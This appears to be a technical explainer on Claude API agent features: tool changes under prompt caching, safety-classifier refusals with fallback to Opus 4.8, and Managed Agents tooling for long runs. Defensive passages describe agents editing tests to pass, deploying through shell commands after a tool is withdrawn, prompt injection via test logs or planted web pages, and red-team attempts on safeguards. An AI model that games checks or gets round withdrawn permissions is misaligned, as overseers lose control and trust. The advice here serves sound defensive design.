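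Fast mode on Opus 5 is still a research preview that customers have to request. Anthropic opened it more widely for Opus 5.5 in October, at $8 and $40. It withdrew fast mode from Opus 4.6 in June and from Opus 4.7 on the day Opus 5 came out, and set 30 November as the date for removing it from Opus 4.8. A product that depends on the extra speed will probably have to change models sooner than one that doesn't.

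## Changing an agent's tools without losing the prompt cache

The tools an agent needs can change during a long task. An agent repairing a program might need a test runner for most of the run and a deployment tool only at the end. Before July 2026, adding the deployment tool partway through the run meant paying for the model to process the whole conversation again.

### How prompt caching works

Before a model writes anything, it converts the text it has received into an internal working state. Anthropic calls this step prefill and describes it as the compute-intensive part of handling input. Prompt caching saves that state, so on the next request the model processes only the new text.

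According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the API puts the tool definitions first in every request, then the system prompt, then the messages. A tool definition gives the tool's name, description and accepted inputs. The API looks up the saved state by a hash, a short code computed from all the text up to a given point, so the lookup fails if any of that text changes. Changing a tool definition therefore invalidates the cache for the entire request, while changing a late message invalidates it only from that point on.

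| Change between requests | What the API has to process again |
|---|---|
| A tool's name, description or inputs | Tools, system prompt and messages |
| Turning web search on or off | System prompt and messages |
| Switching between fast and standard speed | System prompt and messages |
| The rule on whether the model must use a tool | Messages |

Even reordering the tools breaks the cache. A harness that collects tools from several services and lists them in the order the services reply could miss the cache in every round. A harness also loses nearly all of its cache if it drops from fast mode to standard speed after hitting a rate limit.

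Developers have to turn caching on. The API then saves everything in a request up to a marked point, called a breakpoint. Developers can set the breakpoint themselves or use automatic caching, which places it at the end of each request and suits most agents. On the next request, the API looks for a saved entry by checking up to 20 positions, starting at the new breakpoint and moving backward. If a round adds more than 20 positions, the request can miss the cache unless the developer has set a second breakpoint. Several tool calls made at once count as one position, so a round with many calls may still fit within the limit.

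By default an entry lasts five minutes, and each use renews it at no extra charge. The clock starts when a request begins, so the time the model spends writing its reply counts too. If the model then starts a test suite that takes six minutes, the entry will have expired before the harness returns the results. A developer can pay more to keep it for an hour. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives these rates per million tokens:

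| | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input | $5.00 | $4.00 |
| Storing for five minutes | $6.25 | $5.00 |
| Storing for an hour | $10.00 | $8.00 |
| Rereading | $0.50 | $0.20 |

Five-minute storage pays for itself the first time the model rereads the text, and one-hour storage the second time.

On Opus 5, a prompt must have at least 512 tokens for the API to cache it, half the minimum for Opus 4.8. AWS lists the same minimum for Opus 5 on Amazon Bedrock. The API processes shorter prompts without caching them and returns no error. A long run soon passes 512 tokens, so the lower minimum mainly helps small jobs, such as a subagent with brief instructions.

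### Adding and withdrawing a tool

Mid-conversation tool changes avoid the problem by leaving the original tool list alone and putting each change at the end of the conversation. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* describes the method, which works like this:

1. In the first request, the developer declares all the tools and marks those to hold back with the setting defer_loading: true. The API leaves these deferred tools out of the text it gives the model.
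2. The agent works with the remaining tools.
3. When the agent should get a deferred tool, the harness appends a system message containing a tool_addition block with the tool's name. The model can call the tool from then on.
4. To withdraw a tool, the harness appends a system message with a tool_removal block. It can offer the tool again later with another tool_addition.

Suppose a developer wants to give an agent its deployment tool only after the tests pass. In this Python example, run_tests and deploy are ordinary tool definitions, and history holds the conversation up to and including the message that returned the test results.

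```python
if tests_passed:
    history.append({
        "role": "system",
        "content": [{
            "type": "tool_addition",
            "tool": {"type": "tool_reference", "name": "deploy"},
        }],
    })

response = client.beta.messages.create(
    model="claude-opus-5",
    max_tokens=16000,
    betas=["mid-conversation-tool-changes-2026-07-01"],
    cache_control={"type": "ephemeral"},
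    tools=[run_tests, {**deploy, "defer_loading": True}],
    messages=history,
)
```

The tools line is the same in every request, before and after the tests pass. The cache_control line turns on automatic caching. The new system message stays in the history, and the harness has to resend it each time. If the harness later deleted the message, the conversation would no longer match the cached version from that point on.

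The API enforces several rules about these messages and returns an error when a request breaks one:

- The message must come straight after a user message, which includes one that returns tool results, or after a model turn that ends with the result of a tool run on Anthropic's servers. If the API has paused such a turn, the harness must resume it before changing the tools.
- It must be the last message in the request, or the model's reply must follow it. It can't come between a tool call and its result, and it can't open the conversation.
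- Each block must name a tool that the developer declared in the list.
- At least one tool in the list must not be deferred.

The string in the betas line is the beta header for the July version. The feature also works with tools from outside services connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for giving models access to tools and data. One block can add or remove a single MCP tool or all of a service's tools.

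At launch, OpenRouter noted that Sonnet 5 didn't support tool changes and that Amazon Bedrock supported them only on Opus 5. OpenRouter's own customers can make tool changes only through its version of the Messages API, where OpenRouter adds the beta header for them. Anthropic's current documentation lists Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and the newer Fable and Mythos models among the models that accept mid-conversation system messages, which carry tool changes.

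For the July version, OpenRouter told developers to change a tool's definition by withdrawing the old tool and putting the new definition in the next request's tool list. Editing the definitions in that list breaks the cache, so the feature worked best for tools whose definitions were final before the run began.

### What the feature saves

Suppose an agent on Opus 5 has a cached conversation of 200,000 tokens when the developer changes one tool. If the developer edits the tool list, the API has to cache the whole conversation again at $6.25 per million tokens. If the developer sends a tool-change message instead, the API reads the conversation from the cache at $0.50 per million.

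| | One change | Twelve changes |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the tool list | $1.25 | $15.00 |
| Appending a tool-change message | $0.10 | $1.20 |
| Saving | $1.15 | $13.80 |

This assumes the conversation stays at 200,000 tokens, the five-minute cache is still live at each change, and each change comes in a separate request. It leaves out the model's output and the few tokens in the change messages and tool definitions. With one-hour storage, each rewrite would cost $2 and twelve changes would save $22.80.

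A real conversation grows, but the growth has little effect on the saving if the tool changes are spread evenly. In the earlier 200-round example, changing tools every 15 rounds from round 15 to round 180 without losing the cache would save about $13.90. Making those twelve changes by editing the tool list would add about 60% to the run's input cost.

Still, few careful developers would have edited the list twelve times, since they could have declared all twelve tools at the start and told the model when to use each one. If each definition takes 300 tokens, rereading all twelve for 200 rounds costs 36 cents. For a small set of tools, the better reason to hold some back is to keep the agent from using them too early. Cost is a stronger reason when an agent has hundreds of tools or when the developer can't know at the start which ones it will need.

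A cache miss has also become more expensive relative to a hit on newer models. On Opus 5, storing text in the cache for five minutes costs 12.5 times as much as rereading it from there. The ratio is 25 on Opus 5.5 and 50 on Fable 5.2.

### From tool search to inline definitions

Deferred loading predates Opus 5. Anthropic also uses it for tool search, whose tool versions are dated 19 November 2025. The model at first sees only a search tool and any tools the developer hasn't deferred. When it needs another tool, it runs a search, and the API returns the three to five most relevant tools with their full definitions, according to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*. The model then calls one of them. The API adds these definitions to the conversation, not to the top of the request, so the cache survives, as Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching* explains. The main difference is that in tool search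 the model looks for tools as needed, while with a tool_addition block the developer's code chooses them.

The system messages that carry tool changes arrived with Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and required no beta header. Until then, a developer adding an instruction mid-run had to either edit the system prompt, which broke the cache for the whole conversation, or put the instruction in a user message. A user message preserved the cache but gave the instruction less authority, because the model follows system instructions over user instructions when they conflict.

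A system message added mid-conversation preserves the prompt cache and keeps the authority of a system instruction. A harness can use one to tell the model that files have changed on disk or that its token budget is running low. On Opus 5, the harness can also use one to pass on a message the user typed while the agent was working, so that the agent fits the request into its current task instead of starting over. Anthropic advises stating what has changed and avoiding commands such as "ignore what the user said", since the model resists instructions that seem to work against the user.

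Willison thought being able to steer the system prompt mid-conversation sounded "really powerful". He had worried that it wouldn't fit his own software library, which was designed for one system prompt per conversation, but a recent redesign had already fixed this. Other developers may have more work to do if their software has the same limitation.

A reminder added in every round would still pile up in the conversation. On 1 September Anthropic released a beta setting that hides a system message from the model once the next user message or tool result arrives. The harness keeps resending the old copies, so the history stays the same, but the API doesn't charge for them. The setting works only for text, so a tool change needs a separate message.

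With the release of Opus 5.5 on 22 September, Anthropic closed the July version's gap by letting a tool_addition block carry a tool's full definition. The feature is in beta on Anthropic's own API under the header inline-tools-2026-09-15. A developer can add a tool that didn't exist when the run started, or replace a tool's definition from that point on by sending a new one under the same name. The same header covers the older method of adding and withdrawing tools by name. With a second beta header, a developer can also connect a new MCP service during the run.

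Anthropic still recommends declaring known tools at the start and using inline definitions only for the rest. If the original list contains no tool that loads immediately, the first inline definition causes a full cache miss. The computer-use and browser-use tools can't be defined inline during the beta, so developers have to declare them in the original list.

### Checks on altered history

Editing the tool list on Opus 5 costs money, but on some later models it can stop the run. These models have a prefix check that applies when a harness returns their thinking blocks. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Preserved thinking*, each block is tied to the tool list, the system prompt and every earlier message. If any of these has changed, the API can reject the request.

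Anthropic explains its reasons in a help-centre article, also titled *Preserved thinking*. The company wants to stop people from copying Claude's reasoning without permission through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. A user could get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it by altering the conversation before a thinking block. Anthropic acknowledges that developers also edit conversations for legitimate reasons, and names mid-conversation tool changes as one way to adapt.

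| Model | API accounts subject to the check |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | None |
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Those created on or after 31 August 2026 |
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | All |

Because of the split by account age, a company could test an agent on Opus 5.5 with its old account, find that editing the tool list works, and then sell the software to a customer whose newer account gets an error in round 120. Developers can have the API drop the affected thinking blocks instead of returning an error, but the model then works without that reasoning. Anthropic warns that dropping the blocks can greatly increase output and recommends it only as a stopgap.

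For a developer who uses only Opus 5, tool-change messages mainly save money. Using them is also good preparation for moving to Fable 5.2, where editing the tool list is no longer a safe fallback.

### Tools and permissions

A tool_removal block changes which tools the API offers the model. This should make the model less likely to use a tool at the wrong time, but Anthropic doesn't say that it prevents the model from calling a removed tool. The model's earlier calls to the tool are still in the conversation, and it could imitate them.

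The harness runs the developer's own tools, so it can guarantee that a withdrawn tool won't run. It should keep a list of the tools currently allowed and refuse any other call. The harness can also stop a call the model has already made, which withdrawing the tool can't do because a system message can't come between a tool call and its result.

In the deployment example, the harness should get the test result from the test program, not from the model's account of it. A pass applies only to the code that the agent tested, so if the agent edits the code afterwards, the harness should withdraw the deployment tool until the tests pass again. It is also better if the agent can't edit the tests that control deployment, because it could then make them pass without fixing the code.

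Tool search can undermine this arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Tool reference*, deferred tools load when a search returns them, so an agent with the search tool might find the deployment tool before the tests pass. A developer who uses both features could avoid this by leaving the deployment tool out of the original list and defining it inline after the tests pass.

Withdrawing a tool also leaves the agent free to do the same thing by other means. If it can run shell commands on a machine that holds the deployment password, it can deploy the program without the tool. Opus 5's solution to the machine-part task in Anthropic's launch examples shows why a missing tool is a weak barrier. It is much safer to keep the password on a separate service that checks the test results itself.

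The model treats system messages as instructions from the developer. If a harness pasted a test log into the system message announcing that the tests passed, the model would give the log the same authority, including any instructions an attacker had planted in it (prompt injection). Anthropic tells developers to keep such material in tool results. The system message needs only a fixed sentence saying that the tests passed.

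Anthropic also offers controls that don't depend on the model's behaviour. Claude Managed Agents, its hosted service for running agents, gained a policy on 10 September under which the server evaluates each tool call and then runs it, refuses it or waits for a person's approval. Since 20 October, administrators have also been able to turn off web fetch for their whole organisation, and the API then rejects any request that includes the tool.

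## Safety refusals and automatic fallback to another model

A safety classifier can stop an agent by declining one of its requests, even when the user has done nothing unusual. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the classifiers on Opus 5 check everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memory, as well as what the user types. For example, an agent repairing a program may open a file that nobody on the team has looked at in years. If the file contains a working attack that someone saved to reproduce an old bug, a classifier may stop the run.

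Retrying a declined request on the same model rarely helps, because the harness resends the whole conversation, including the file. Fallback instead runs the request on another model, which for Opus 5 is Opus 4.8.

### What the classifiers block

Anthropic screens for harmful cyber use in two stages. First, a probe, which reads the model's internal activity, checks all traffic. When the probe flags something, a language model trained for this task also examines it, and the two results together determine whether the request is allowed. Anthropic weighted the training examples toward longer agentic tasks because those can enable widespread abuse.

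In a post about Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic sorted cyber work into four groups:

| Group | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, data theft | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large share |
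| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests. It calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. *False Positives*, an article on the news site it-daily, describes developer reports that Fable 5 switched to an older model when asked to scan source code for unused lines, and that words such as "unsafe" or "hook" in a project could trigger a block.

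Opus 5 uses the same cyber classifier, except that it lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities. The classifier still blocks penetration testing, exploit writing, and searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs. Anthropic reasons that people who have the source code are more likely to be defending it, while attackers often have only the compiled version.

Anthropic expects the cyber classifiers to intervene around 85% less often on Opus 5 than on Fable 5. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes an early Anthropic figure that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions had no fallback. That figure covers every category, not only cyber. As a rough estimate, if fallbacks in every category fell by 85%, fewer than 0.75% of Opus 5 sessions would have one. Long runs give a classifier many more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly stopped one request in 10,000,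 about 2% of 200-round runs would have at least one stop.

Opus 5 has the same biology protections as Opus 4.8. For cybersecurity, it uses Fable 5's classifier without the block on searching source code, and it catches nearly as many harmful requests as Fable 5 and far more than Opus 4.8. Anthropic's announcement likens the safeguards to Opus 4.8's, with stronger guardrails on "a narrow range of cyber tasks", while the system card says they match Fable 5's with one change. Both descriptions are defensible, though "narrow" understates restrictions that cover the whole profession of penetration testing. Anthropic expects ordinary programmers to notice little difference from earlier Opus models, because Opus 5 blocks much less defensive coding than Fable 5.

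Anthropic had good reason to give Opus 5 stronger safeguards than Opus 4.8. With safeguards off, Opus 5 built a full working exploit in 131 of 250 attempts in a test using flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with 22 for Opus 4.8. Three outside firms tried to get past the safeguards on an early version of Opus 5. Trajectory Labs completed one of the test tasks in about 100 hours of work, and 10a Labs and Gray Swan completed none.

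### A declined request, step by step

Suppose that the program-repair agent opens the file with the saved attack in round 120, and that the developer has turned on default fallback. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes what happens next:

1. The harness sends the conversation to Opus 5, and a classifier declines the request under the category "cyber".
2. The API looks up the model that Anthropic recommends for that category and runs the same request on Opus 4.8.
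3. Opus 4.8 answers, and the API returns its answer as the response to the original request.
4. The response names Opus 4.8 as the model. It also contains a fallback block, which marks the handover and gives both models and the category, and a usage record listing each attempt.

This Python example turns on default fallback and checks the result. The functions pause_run and log_fallback stand for code the developer writes.

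```python
response = client.beta.messages.create(
    model="claude-opus-5",
    max_tokens=16000,
    thinking={"type": "adaptive"},
    fallbacks="default",
    betas=["server-side-fallback-2026-07-01"],
    tools=tools,
    messages=history,
)

attempts = response.usage.iterations or []
if response.stop_reason == "refusal":
    pause_run(response.stop_details)
elif any(a.type == "fallback_message" for a in attempts):
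    log_fallback(response.model)
```

Without the fallbacks line, the harness would receive the refusal. The API sends it as a normal response with HTTP status 200, which means success, and the stop reason "refusal". If the classifier acted before the model wrote anything, the response has no content. A simple harness would treat this response as the end of the task, so the run would stop at round 120 and look finished.

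The category determines whether fallback is possible. These are the ones relevant to Opus 5:

| Category | What it covers | Fallback from Opus 5 | Charge if declined before any output |
|---|---|---|---|
| cyber | Possible help with cyberattacks | Opus 4.8 | No |
| bio | Possible help with biological harm | None | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Getting the model to write out its internal reasoning | None | Yes |
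| general_harms | Other areas of the usage policy | Not published | No |

A harness can trigger the reasoning_extraction category by accident. Many developers ask agents to keep a running log of their reasoning or to fill in a "reasoning" field with each tool call, and the classifier may flag this as an attempt to copy the model. The instruction may be in a skill or a tool description, where it is easy to overlook. Since no other model will handle the request, the developer has to change the prompt. Anthropic suggests asking for a summary of actions or a short explanation instead.

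### Choosing who retries

Anthropic introduced opt-in fallback on 9 June 2026 with Fable 5, and added the default mode on 24 July. Developers now have four options:

| Method | Who chooses the second model | What sends the retry | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default routing | Anthropic, by category | The API | Anthropic's API, including the version it runs on Google Cloud |
| Named list | The developer, up to three models | The API | Same as default routing |
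| SDK middleware | The developer | Anthropic's software library, on the developer's side | Any platform |
| Custom code | The developer | The developer's program | Any platform |

Default routing needs the least upkeep because Anthropic can change its recommendations without the developer having to edit anything. A named list suits a company that has tested particular models and doesn't want an untested one to answer. The difference is small for Opus 5 because, according to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, its only permitted fallback target is Opus 4.8.

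A named list lets the developer change some settings for the retry, including thinking and effort. This could matter when a request omits the thinking setting and relies on Opus 5's default, because the substitute may then run without thinking. Anthropic doesn't discuss this case, but requesting adaptive thinking explicitly, as in the example above, works on both models.

The request also has to be valid for every model on the list, or the API rejects it before running anything. When Anthropic released per-message effort in September, it listed Opus 5 among the supported models but not Opus 4.8, so an agent that changes effort this way may be unable to name Opus 4.8 as its fallback.

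Client-side retries take more work but also cover platforms where the API can't retry. The SDK middleware tries the models on the developer's list in order and records which one accepted the request, if the program shares one state object across the conversation.

### Declines in the middle of an answer

A classifier can also decline a request after the model has started writing. The outcome then depends on whether the harness streams the response, receiving it piece by piece as the model generates it.

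With streaming, the harness keeps the text that has already arrived, and Opus 4.8 continues from there without Opus 5's thinking or tool calls from that attempt. If Opus 5 had worked out why a test was failing but hadn't written it down, Opus 4.8 has to work it out again. Without streaming, the API leaves out the partial answer and Opus 4.8 starts from the original request.

If Opus 5 has already streamed a call to one of the developer's tools when the fallback occurs, the harness has to drop that call from the history before the next round. A harness that runs each tool call as soon as it streams in might already have changed a file, and the conversation Opus 4.8 reads would have no record of the change. Waiting for the whole response before running any tools is safer.

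The harness should leave the fallback block exactly where it appeared, because the API uses its position to check the thinking blocks around it. It is less clear what happens to Opus 5's reasoning from earlier rounds. Anthropic says fallback models normally can't use another model's thinking blocks, but Opus 5 is not among the specific cases it lists, which are Fable 5 and several later models.

### The rest of the run

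For about an hour after a fallback, the API sends further requests in that conversation directly to the model that answered. This is called sticky routing, and it saves the customer from waiting for, and sometimes paying for, a refusal in every round.

The drawback of sticky routing is that one false alarm can affect many requests. If each round takes two minutes, Opus 4.8 could handle the next 30 rounds. After that hour, the API may try Opus 5 again, but the file that triggered the false alarm will probably still be in the conversation unless the harness has removed it, for example by summarising the earlier rounds. If the file is still there, the classifier may well decline again. Anthropic also warns that sticky routing isn't guaranteed, so a run could switch back to Opus 5 at any point.

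In Claude Code and Anthropic's other apps, automatic fallback to a less capable model is on by default, and the conversation stays on that model until the user switches back. If the user turns fallback off, the conversation pauses instead. This lets the user decide how to proceed, but it can stall an unattended run.

### Charges and fallback credit

Anthropic has changed its billing for refusals twice. On 2 June it stopped charging for API requests that a classifier declined before the model wrote anything. On 24 September it started charging for them again in three categories: biology, reasoning extraction and the development of competing language models. Opus 5's classifiers don't cover the last category. Anthropic says the charges are meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that false alarms are rare in these categories. Cyber refusals before any output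 are still free, which suggests that Anthropic is less confident that false alarms are rare there.

For the charged categories, the customer pays the normal price for a request refused before any output. On Opus 5, a refused request with 200,000 uncached input tokens costs $1, so a harness that keeps resending it can waste a noticeable amount of money. In every category, if the refusal comes partway through an answer, the customer pays for the input and the output written so far.

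A fallback could also be expensive because each model has its own prompt cache, so the API has to cache the whole conversation again for Opus 4.8. Fallback credit removes the extra cost by charging for the retry as if the conversation had always been on Opus 4.8. The API and the SDK middleware apply the credit automatically.

Developers who write their own retry code have to claim the credit with a token from the refusal. The token expires after five minutes, so a harness that waits for a person to approve the switch will often lose the credit. The retry's messages, tools and thinking settings must also match the declined request exactly, apart from one added message when Opus 4.8 is to continue a partial answer. Removing old thinking blocks can therefore forfeit the credit, as can sending different beta headers.

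### Exceptions to "always"

At launch, Anthropic said that with automatic fallback on, requests "always route to the best available model by default rather than being blocked". Its own documentation gives several exceptions:

- The category has no recommended fallback. On Opus 5 this includes reasoning extraction and biology.
- Opus 4.8 is overloaded or has reached its rate limit. The API then skips the retry and returns Opus 5's refusal, with a suggestion of which model to try directly.
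- Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and declines the request too.
- Opus 5 itself is overloaded. Fallback responds only to safety refusals, so the API returns the error.
- The request is part of a batch, which doesn't support server-side fallback.

The overload case is the most worrying for a company that runs many agents, because the agents' fallbacks all share the same Opus 4.8 rate limit. Fallbacks are therefore most likely to fail when many agents need them at once. Anthropic advises developers to make sure the limit is high enough for the number of refusals they expect.

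The API chooses the "best available" model only from the permitted targets, so a customer with access to Fable 5 still falls back from Opus 5 to the older Opus 4.8. The launch claim holds for most cyber refusals in normal conditions, but a harness still needs to handle any refusal the API returns.

### Detecting the change of model

Anthropic has already had to apologise for lowering a model's performance without telling users. When it released Fable 5, safeguards limited the model's effectiveness on some requests about developing advanced language models. Anthropic expected this to affect roughly 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). After an outcry, the company said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguards visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but said it would be much better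 to drop that category of refusals entirely.

With API fallback, by contrast, every response includes the name of the model that answered. But if the harness doesn't use that information, readers of the final report still won't know about the drop in capability. The drop could be large, since Opus 5 more than doubled Opus 4.8's score on Frontier-Bench. Developers who followed the advice to delete instructions such as "double-check your answer" would also be affected, because Opus 4.8 has a weaker habit of checking its work without being told to.

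The fallback block alone is not enough to detect an answer from a fallback model. Under sticky routing, later responses don't contain the block, because no model declined those requests. Their usage records still have an entry of type `fallback_message`, so the code above checks for it. Error-rate monitoring also misses refusals, because the API reports them as successes. Anthropic recommends logging every refusal and every answer from a fallback model, then raising an alert when the two counts diverge.

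Subagents also need a fallback setting, because calls that a tool makes to a model don't inherit it. Without one, a refusal could stop a subagent while the main agent carries on without its results.

An attacker may be able to trigger a fallback on purpose. If an agent reads a web page where the attacker has planted exploit code, the run could move to Opus 4.8, which is less resistant to prompt injection. Anthropic doesn't report any such attack, but the possibility is a reason to log which document the agent had just read when a classifier declined a request.

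Companies that do legitimate security work can apply to the Cyber Verification Program for a version of Opus 5 with fewer restrictions. According to Anthropic's help article, Opus 5.5 isn't available in the program, so some security teams have a reason to stay on Opus 5.

### The effect of fallback on safety

Anthropic tested Opus 5 with its classifiers and fallback switched on (system card, section 6.4.7). It used its automated behavioural audit, in which one model puts another through simulated situations and a judge model scores the behaviour, and ran about 1,000 investigations for each model. Opus 5 did worse on several measures with fallback on. For example, the combined system was more willing to help with prohibited cyberattacks than Opus 5 alone, though less willing than previously released models.

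Opus 5 behaved as well as Opus 4.8 or better on almost every measure, so fallback sends some of the riskiest requests to a slightly less well-behaved model. Anthropic argues that the combined system is still safer because Opus 4.8 can do less damage when it does help. The Firefox results support this argument, but the audit scores can't confirm it, because scores this low mostly measure how willing a model is to help, not how useful its help would be to an attacker.

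Anthropic's argument also applies mainly to people with bad intentions. An honest customer whose request is flagged by mistake gets Opus 4.8, a less capable model that was also more prone to reckless tool use in the main audit. If the agent can change or delete important data, pausing the run may be safer than letting Opus 4.8 finish it unattended.

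## Tools for running agents over hours and days

An agent that works through the night needs several things that a model doesn't provide: somewhere to run commands and keep files, notes that survive when its context window fills up, a test for when the job is done, and a limit on what it can spend. Developers can build all this into their own harness or use Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service, which provides it. Claude Code also includes much of it.

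Most of these tools are older than Opus 5. Anthropic's API release notes give these dates for 2026:

| Date | What became available |
|---|---|
| 5 February | Compaction in the API |
| 8 April | Claude Managed Agents |
| 23 April | Memory stores |
| 6 May | Outcomes, webhooks and dreams |
| 28 May | Workflows in Claude Code |
| 9 June | Scheduled runs |
| 22 July | Effort setting and starting events in Managed Agents |
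| 24 July | Opus 5, with tool changes and default fallback |
| 7 August | Session budgets, and the advisor in Managed Agents |
| 14 September | Compaction on demand |
| 9 October | Dynamic workflows in Managed Agents |
| 2 November | Message threads |

The two beta features of 24 July were the only ones Anthropic announced with Opus 5. Nearly all the Managed Agents tools work with any Claude model, so if a company's long runs improved between July and the autumn, the model may not be the only reason.

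### Setting up an overnight run

Suppose a company wants to replace the database library in a 400-file program. The agent starts at 10 p.m., and an engineer will look at the result at 7 a.m.

In Managed Agents, the developer first defines an agent (its model, effort level, instructions and tools) and an environment for it to run in. Each run is a session with a sandbox, an isolated workspace where the agent can edit files and run tests. This Python example starts a session. RUBRIC stands for the developer's list of criteria, and the budget is in cents, so "6000" means $60.

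```python
spending_limit = {
    "max_list_cost": {"currency": "USD", "amount": "6000"},
    "type": "limit",
}
task = {
    "type": "user.define_outcome",
    "max_iterations": 10,
    "rubric": {"content": RUBRIC, "type": "text"},
    "description": "Replace the old database library in every file",
}
notes = {"memory_store_id": store.id, "type": "memory_store"}

session = client.beta.sessions.create(
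    environment_id=environment.id,
    agent=agent.id,
    initial_events=[task],
    resources=[notes],
    budget=spending_limit,
)
```

Since 22 July, developers have been able to include up to 50 starting events in the request that creates a session, and the agent begins work immediately. Before that, they had to send a second request to start the work. If a tool returns more than 100,000 characters, the service saves the output as a file and gives the model a shortened preview, so a huge test log doesn't fill the context window.

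The service saves the sandbox, including its files and installed packages, whenever the session goes idle, and it keeps the conversation until the developer deletes the session. Because of this storage, companies with a zero-data-retention agreement can't use Managed Agents unless they host the sandbox themselves. Opus 5's looser data rules don't change this for the fully hosted service.

### Deciding when the work is done

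The starting event in the example defines an outcome. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes a loop in which the agent does the work and a separate grader checks it against each criterion in the rubric. If the work fails a criterion, the agent gets the grader's explanation and revises it. The loop runs for three iterations by default and 20 at most.

The grader has its own context window, so the agent's reasons for taking a shortcut don't influence it. Nowicki and Bhat (2026) warn in *Outcomes* that agents are "good at producing things that look done". In their example, an agent writes a research brief, and the grader opens every link and checks every quotation. For the database job, a good rubric would require that the full test suite passes and that no file still imports the old library. A criterion such as "the code is clean" would give erratic grades.

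Anthropic's April launch post, *Claude Managed Agents*, reports that this approach raised success by up to 10 points over ordinary prompting in internal tests on generating structured files. The tests predate Opus 5.

The iteration limit can end an overnight run early. If the work fails its last permitted evaluation at 1 a.m., the agent gets one closing turn and the session goes idle with six hours left. A rubric that contradicts the task description also ends the loop. The engineer therefore needs to check the outcome's result, because a session can go idle without the job being finished.

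### Where a session can stall

According to Anthropic's *Session event stream*, a session goes idle for one of three reasons:

| Stop reason | What happened | What restarts the work |
|---|---|---|
| end_turn | The agent finished its turn, or someone interrupted it | A new message |
| requires_action | A tool call needs an approval, or a result from the developer's software | The approval or result |
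| budget_reached | The session reached its spending limit | Raising or removing the limit |

If the agent asks at 10:40 p.m. for permission to install a package and nobody answers until morning, it does nothing for more than eight hours. It also stalls if it calls a tool on the company's own server and that server is down. Developers can reduce the risk of these delays by deciding beforehand which calls need a person's approval.

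The software that follows the session has to distinguish these stop reasons. Anthropic's simplest sample program stops listening at the first idle event, whatever caused it. That is fine for a short demonstration, but in an overnight run the program could treat a request for approval as the end of the job.

Webhooks are messages that the service sends to the developer's server when something changes, so nobody has to watch the session. A webhook could alert an engineer when the agent needs an answer. But according to Anthropic's *Subscribe to webhooks*, the service tries each delivery only three times, waiting no more than two minutes between attempts, and then drops the message. A ten-minute outage of the developer's server could mean missing the only notice that the agent has stalled, so it helps to have a program check the session's status periodically too.

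### Running it every night

A company with a recurring job can have Managed Agents start a new session on a schedule. A nightly run's start time may be off by up to nine minutes. Anthropic's *Scheduled deployments* describes more serious failures. If a rate limit stops the service from creating a session, the service doesn't try again until the next night. If someone has archived the environment, the schedule pauses, and the service doesn't make up the missed runs.

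A schedule also keeps using the version of the agent it started with, so an engineer who corrects the agent's instructions will keep getting the old behaviour until they update the schedule too. The webhook event `deployment_run.succeeded` means only that the service created the session, and the work itself may still fail.

### Limiting what it spends

Anthropic's guide to budgets gives the example of a coding loop that retries a flaky test (one that passes or fails unpredictably) until morning. The iteration limit on outcomes wouldn't necessarily stop the loop, since all the retries could happen before the first evaluation. Task budgets, which Anthropic introduced in April, show the model a countdown of its remaining tokens, but they are only advisory.

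Since 7 August, developers have been able to set a hard limit on spending in a Managed Agents session. According to Anthropic's *Session budgets*, the limit covers tokens at list prices, web searches at $10 per thousand, and running time at 8 cents an hour, or 72 cents for nine hours. At the limit, the session pauses with its files and conversation intact, and continues once the developer raises the limit. This is less disruptive than the spending limit in the Claude Agent SDK, which ends the run with an error.

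The pause can still leave the agent idle for much of the night. At one round a minute, with the same token counts as the earlier 200-round example, cached input alone would cost $50 after about 300 rounds. A $50 budget would therefore pause the agent by 3 a.m., or sooner once output is included.

Developers must set the budget when they create the session, because they can't add one later. The service checks the total between requests, so each of the session's agents can overshoot by one request. The output of the longest possible Opus 5 response costs $3.20. For scheduled jobs, the budget applies to each run, so a $60 limit on a nightly job allows $1,800 in a 30-day month.

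### Asking a stronger model

Managed Agents gained an advisor on the same day as budgets, though the Messages API had had a similar tool since April. The advisor is a second model, at least as capable as the agent's own, that the agent can consult while doing the work itself. For example, an agent running on Opus 5 could ask Fable 5.2 how to handle database transactions before changing 400 files. The advisor could catch a bad plan at that point, whereas the grader would catch it only after the agent had carried it out.

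Early consultations are also cheaper. According to Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, each one sends the advisor the conversation so far and is billed at the advisor's rates. At Fable 5.2's ordinary price, the input costs 16 cents for 20,000 tokens of conversation and $3.20 for 400,000, though caching can reduce this when consultations come close together.

If a consultation fails, the agent carries on without it. Some advisors, such as Opus 5.5, give advice that the developer can't read. The agent gets the full text, but the developer sees only a placeholder. An engineer reviewing an overnight run might see that the agent changed its plan but be unable to read the advice that prompted it.

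### Memory stores and dreams

Each new session starts with an empty conversation. If the agent discovered on Monday that one test fails whenever the backup server is busy, it would have to discover this again on Tuesday. A memory store avoids this repetition by keeping a collection of text documents that appears in the sandbox as a folder. The agent reads and edits these documents with its ordinary file tools.

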